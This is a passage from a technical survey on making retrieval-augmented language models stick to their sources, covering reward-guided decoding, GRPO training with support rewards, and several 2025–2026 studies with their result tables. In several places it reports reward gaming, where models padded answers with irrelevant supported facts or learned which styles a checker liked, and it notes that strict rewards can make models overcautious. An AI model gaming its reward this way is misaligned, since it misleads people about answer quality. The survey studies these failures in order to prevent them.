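| KILT-NQ | Correct | 35.4 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| TriviaQA | Correct | 62.0 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 89.4 | 86.8 |
| SQuAD | Correct | 32.4 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| ConflictBank | False | 56.4 | 15.0 | 50.2 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| NQ-Swap | False | 70.0 | 27.0 | 71.5 | 63.0 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | False | 84.6 | 10.0 | 75.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The largest gain was 65.4 points, on CounterFact in truth mode. Ordinary RAG had received the same warning that the text might be misleading, so the warning alone does not explain the gain. In truth mode, the other four models also improved by 13 to 53 points on every dataset with false text.

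Both stages improved accuracy. With Qwen2.5-14B, the full method averaged 73.7% accuracy on the false-text sets in truth mode, compared with 63.0% without the first stage and 52.8% without the token-level stage.

In truth mode, every model lost some accuracy when the text was correct. Qwen3-32B lost an average of 2.4 points when the text was correct and gained an average of 48.4 when it was false. IGD would therefore raise that model's overall accuracy if more than about 5% of questions came with false text. For the other models, the threshold was between 9% and 15%. Half of the question sets in the tests used false text, a far higher share than is likely in a well-maintained document collection.

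IGD can recover only facts that the model already knows. In truth mode, 58.3% of its answers across the false-text tests were true, but 22.5% still repeated the false text. IGD also needs access to the model's probabilities, and the model has to make five predictions for each token instead of one. The tests used short answers. They also specified the mode for each question, so they don't show whether a system could infer the mode from an ordinary request.

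### Following documents or weighing them against stored knowledge

Li and colleagues make the case for following documents strictly. They write that a model asked to answer from evidence "should not silently fill such gaps from memory". The model may use stored knowledge to interpret a passage, but not to give an answer the passage doesn't support. The user can then check every statement against the documents.

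This rule suits questions about the documents themselves. Someone who asks what a contract requires needs to know what is written there, even if it is mistaken. The rule also suits private and recent information, where a model's stored knowledge is weakest. In 2023, for example, the United States added sesame as the ninth major food allergen that labels must declare. A model trained before then might answer "eight" with high confidence, even when an up-to-date document lists nine.

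Jiang et al. and Jin et al. argue that retrieved text should not always be trusted. When someone asks a factual question and the system searches the open web, the documents are only a means of finding the answer, and faithfully repeating a planted falsehood does not help the person asking. In this case, it makes more sense for the model to weigh the text against its stored knowledge, particularly for long-established facts such as the capital of France.

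A model's stored knowledge can also be wrong. When Opus 5.5 had no passage containing the answer, its answers were graded wrong more often than right. This shows why a model's answer, however confident, should not automatically override a document, although those questions did not test false text. For a system meant to answer from a particular collection, keeping strictly to the retrieved text is the better default. A general assistant has more reason to depart from its sources, but the user needs to know when it does.

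An answer can keep retrieved text and stored knowledge separate. For the neuron question, it could be "The passage gives 97 billion, but the usual estimate is about 86 billion." The user learns what the document contains and that there is a reason to doubt it. An ordinary support reward would penalise the second half of the quoted sentence, so the scorer would need a separate rule for statements that the answer openly attributes to stored knowledge.

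## Using the reward during decoding or during training

Developers can also use a support reward to train a model. Training changes the model's weights so that it writes supported answers more often, and the trained model needs no scorer when it answers a question.

### The shared objective

Reward-guided decoding and training on a reward usually pursue the same objective. Let p be the base model and π the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the adjusted system writes each complete answer. The best policy maximises

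average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ p)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y) − log p(y) over the answers y that the policy writes. It is 0 if the policy π matches the base model p and grows as π moves away from p. The number β sets how much the divergence counts against the reward.

To find the best policy, let Z be the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible answers, where r(y) is the reward, and let p*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z. The objective then equals

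β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is smallest when π equals p*. The best policy is therefore p*, which is also the ideal distribution for reward-guided decoding with a reward weight of 1/β.

In the earlier Tarnbrook example, a reward weight of 2 raised the share of supported answers from 48% to 87%. The resulting policy is the best one when β is 0.5, with an objective value of 0.70. A policy that wrote only supported answers would have an average reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.37, so its objective value would be only 0.63.

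*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes reward guidance as the decoding-time counterpart of RLHF. A decoder approximates p* afresh for each answer, while training moves the weights towards it in many small updates. Several recent studies make these updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and each answer gets an advantage:

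advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update makes tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and tokens in answers with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Cost, control and lasting change

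Guided decoding adds computation to every answer. Training takes a lot of computation once, and afterwards each answer takes as much as before, or less if the trained model writes shorter answers. If a training run takes as much computation as a million ordinary answers and guidance would double the computation for each answer, training uses less in total after a million questions. The computation needed for training varies widely. Nie and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters in about 29 GPU-hours, whereas Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, report that each training run for a 7-billion-parameter search model took several days on tens of GPUs.

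An operator can change a decoding reward for every request, for example by setting its weight to 0 for a poem and raising it for a summary of a patient's record. Training fixes the reward and β in advance, so changing either requires retraining. Training can be reversible, though. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, train small add-ons to a frozen base model, and an operator could remove the add-ons to restore the original model.

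Only training improves the model itself. It can also make up for rare tokens better than sampling a few drafts can, because it covers thousands of prompts and what the model learns from one can carry over to others. This generalisation can also damage skills unrelated to the reward.

### A yes-or-no reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) looked for a reward that would reduce false statements without this damage. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on factual prompts from real conversations. For each prompt they stored up to ten web pages. During training, a search program picked from these pages the eight passages that best matched the model's answer, and Qwen3-32B compared the whole answer with them. The *binary retrieval-augmented reward* was 0 if Qwen3-32B found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

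The model being trained did not receive the passages, so the experiment tested its use of stored knowledge rather than RAG. The reward also does not penalize added facts that the passages don't contradict. An answer that invented Ruth Tarnbrook as the founder would earn a reward of 1 unless a passage named someone else.

The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The graded reward, VeriScore, is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. AlpacaEval, one of the ten skill tests in the last column, uses a language model to judge answers to general requests.

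| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Incorrect short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The two rewards did about equally well on long answers, but the graded one made the model much worse at general requests. Chen and colleagues stopped training if a version of the model lost more than 10% on any of the skill tests, so those tests are not a fully independent check.

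Most of the improvement on short answers came from abstaining. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model replied "I don't know" 55.2% of the time. Incorrect answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of responses, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the instructions required a guess, the model was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its ability to answer correctly.

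The shared objective explains this pattern. "I don't know" contradicts no passage, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer, and answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the base model. The model therefore continues to answer questions it usually gets right. On questions it usually gets wrong, most of the probability taken from wrong answers can move to "I don't know", if the base model sometimes gives that reply.

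In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). The model needed the drift penalty to keep its answers useful. In one test with β at 0.001, it wrote very short answers with few errors and little information. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

### Why partial credit caused problems

With a graded reward, a model can raise its score without correcting its mistakes. For example, if an answer gives the wrong founding year for Tarnbrook Instruments, adding supported but unrequested facts raises the graded reward, while the binary reward stays at 0 until the year is right. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on the graded reward added irrelevant facts and replaced details with safe generalities.

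Graded scores also vary with how a program splits the answer into claims and which passages it finds. GRPO can amplify this noise because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Eight answers that score between 0.80 and 0.82 can get advantages as large as eight that score between 0 and 1. A binary reward gives eight acceptable answers the same score, so they don't change the model. Checking each answer as a whole was also two to four times as fast as checking its claims separately.

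The successful reward combined a strict verdict with a check of the whole answer. Making the reward binary was not enough by itself, since turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5 still made general answers worse. A 0-to-10 rating from the same checker also made them worse, because the model learned which styles the checker rated highly.

*BALTO* (2026) points out that a strict reward can make a model overcautious, because a low reward for the whole answer makes its correct tokens less likely along with the few wrong ones. If every answer to a hard prompt contains an error, a binary reward also gives GRPO nothing to learn from. In *FAITH* (2026), a graded reward improved the precision of Llama3-8B by 1.52% over ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.7% for a binary reward. However, the graded reward also took the model's uncertainty into account, while the binary one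 judged only correctness.

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds. An answer with no unsupported passages earns 1 plus a reward for good writing. Any other answer gets a penalty equal to the unsupported share of its text and no credit for writing. On questions about supplied documents, this reduced the hallucination rate of Qwen3-4B from 3.29% to 1.02%. The model that gave the reward also measured these rates, and it caught only 72% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth, so the true rates may be higher.

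### Rewarding the influence of a document

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, trained models on questions with retrieved documents in their input. Their reward compares how likely the model finds its own answer y with and without a key document:

E(y) = log p(y | question, all documents) − log p(y | question, all documents except d)

Here d is the supporting document whose removal makes the answer least likely. The reward is E(y) / √T when E(y) exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. This is close to the reward in context-aware decoding, summed over a whole answer. The training data identify the supporting documents, but an ordinary RAG system would have to find them.

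Tan and colleagues divided by √T as a compromise. Without a correction for length, the models wrote repetitive answers until they reached the length limit. When they divided by T instead, answer length stopped changing and learning slowed.

Two Qwen3 models were tested on PRGB, which replaces facts with placeholders so that the models cannot answer from stored knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. All versions were first trained on example answers, and the accuracy reward checks whether the answer contains the reference answer.

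| Model | No reward | Accuracy reward | Contrast reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, with reasoning | 84.7 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| 8 billion, without reasoning | 74.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| 30 billion, with reasoning | 84.5 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| 30 billion, without reasoning | 73.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

The contrast reward beat the accuracy reward by 0 to 3.6 points. These scores measure correct use of the documents and would not detect an invented detail next to the right answer. On another set of tests, accuracy without documents stayed nearly constant during training while the benefit of having documents grew, so the model had become better at reading its sources without learning more facts.

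CTRL-RAG omits the drift penalty from the shared objective. Tan and colleagues tried training with the penalty included, at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.05, and every run collapsed within 20 steps into falling rewards, garbled text or repetition. They explain that the reward makes the model more confident in its answers, which the penalty opposes. They also warn that the reward can penalise a correct answer when the documents are wrong.

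### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Nie and colleagues observed that rewarding small models only for the final answer can make the reasoning before it less faithful. Their method, FaithRL, uses a small checker to compare each sentence of the reasoning with the source. If the final answer is right, supported sentences get a reward of 1 and unsupported ones get −1. If the answer is wrong, all of the reasoning gets −1.

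FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there. The two versions share the same beginning, so the difference between their rewards applies to what follows the cut. A decoder could use the same procedure to repair an answer, but FaithRL uses the comparison to train the model. Another term penalises repetition, because the model could otherwise increase its reward by restating supported sentences.

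The table gives averages over five question sets. "Faithful" is the percentage of final answers that a judge model labeled as supported, and "accuracy" measures overlap with the reference answers.

| Model | Untrained: faithful / accuracy | Answer reward only: faithful / accuracy | FaithRL: faithful / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
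| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

On news questions that the DeepSeek model answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Without resampling, only 67.2% of that model's answers were faithful, barely more than before training. Training on the answer reward lowered the model's accuracy, which it was supposed to raise. This suggests that the baseline run went badly, so the DeepSeek comparison may overstate FaithRL's advantage.

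*GRACE* (2026) found a similar conflict in Qwen3-1.7B. Training on the task reward alone improved the answers but lowered the faithfulness of the reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both, and it also helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The timing of such a reward can matter. Zhou and colleagues rewarded a search model for reasoning that made proper use of the results it had just retrieved. When they applied the reward from the start, faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.766, but the share of exactly correct answers rose only from 43.1% to 43.3%. When they introduced it after the first pass through the training data, faithfulness reached 0.697 and 44.7% of answers were exactly correct. They suspect that the early reward discouraged the model from trying different ways of reasoning. The accuracy figures are more reliable than the faithfulness scores,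 because the model that supplied the reward also measured faithfulness.

### Rewards from internal attention signals

Jia and colleagues take their reward from the base model's attention heads. Their system has three parts, which plan the query, select the evidence and write the answer. A small network called a critic reads the size of selected heads' output vectors as the model processes the answer, and estimates a risk H between 0 and 1. All three parts learn from the same reward:

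reward = overlap with the reference answer − 0.08 × H

Jia and colleagues trained the critic on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, then froze it. On new pairs, it rated the false answer riskier about 76% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether answers to RAGTruth questions contained unsupported claims. With Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of answers did, compared with 32.0% for the best competing method, a three-part system trained only on overlap. The rates were 24.7% and 30.3% with Llama3-8B, and 27.7% and 31.0% with Llama2-13B.

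It is unclear how much of this reduction came from the critic, because the researchers reported accuracy but no hallucination rate for the experiment without it. In another control, they shuffled the critic's scores among answers, so that the penalties no longer matched the text. On RAGTruth, F1, the overlap measure, was 44.4 without the critic, 46.2 with shuffled scores and 47.9 with the real ones. The shuffled scores produced about half of the gain in F1, although they made recall much worse.

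A more serious problem is that a critic that has learned to separate true answers from false ones may still give a justified refusal a high risk score. In one example, the system had to say why a Russian grand duke's wife died, but the passages it selected did not give a cause. It answered "not mentioned", and the critic scored this as high risk. Training on such scores would discourage the only reply the passages supported.

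### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares guided decoding with training using the same support reward, base model and test. Zhang and colleagues came close with RAG-Reward. Their reward model chose the best of 16 drafts for each prompt, and they trained the base model on the chosen drafts. The reward covered completeness, brevity and citations as well as unsupported claims. In 150 comparisons, people preferred the trained Mistral model's answer to the original model's 66% of the time. But the test did not include the best of 16 drafts from the original model, so the results don't show how much of the benefit of selection the training preserved, or whether training improved on selection.

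*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends choosing a method based on how often the reward gives useful feedback, the structure of the task and the available computing power. For a support reward, the number of requests and whether the rule needs to change between them matter at least as much.

### Access to logits

Token-level guidance needs the model's logits at every step. Anyone who runs an open model has them, but many commercial services return only text or the probabilities of a few tokens, as Choi and colleagues found when they guided GPT-3.5.

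Selecting among drafts requires only the text, not the logits. Training requires either access to the weights or a training service from the provider, but the trained model can then be used without access to the logits.

### Which text to score when a model reasons first

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and some of them only raise possibilities, as in "Could the firm date from 1978? No, the passage gives 1987." A scorer that rejects every unsupported sentence could penalise the question even though the reasoning is sound. If the decoder scores only the final answer, the reward may come too late, because a model that has already concluded 1978 in its reasoning will almost certainly repeat it in the answer.

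Choosing among complete attempts avoids part of this problem. Each attempt has its own reasoning, but the scorer evaluates only the final answers, so the method also works when a service hides the reasoning from the user. The method does not ensure that the reasoning is faithful, which matters if people will read it or the system will act on it. Guiding every token of the reasoning would be slow. Burapacheep's entailment reward needs 12 classifier calls per token, or 60,000 calls for 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

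Switching the reasoning off would make guidance simpler but could lower scores by more than the reward raises them. In the CTRL-RAG experiments, the versions that reasoned first scored about 10 points higher on PRGB before any training on rewards, and no reward added more than 5.5 points.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

Most of the decoding experiments used open models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. A few used larger ones, such as LLaMA-30B and Qwen3-32B. Choi and colleagues also ran a small test on GPT-3.5. None of these experiments steered a 2026 frontier model.

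*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that gains on weak models will carry over to stronger ones. It tested 15 methods on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the main comparison, none of the token-level methods, including both earlier techniques and newly trained add-ons, did better than adjusting the temperature. The best add-on scored 2.0 points below greedy decoding on TruthfulQA. Having models criticise their own answers appeared to help, but this gain became a loss of 3.9 points when GPT-6 Astra, which was used only as a judge, assessed the results. These tests mainly concern whether answers are true, so they do not rule out a benefit from comparing text with retrieved documents.

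Better base models also make fewer errors to correct, as Harary and colleagues found with three sizes of Llama. If that pattern continued, a frontier model would gain little on easy summaries, where it rarely invents facts, and more on long or difficult documents, where it still makes many errors.
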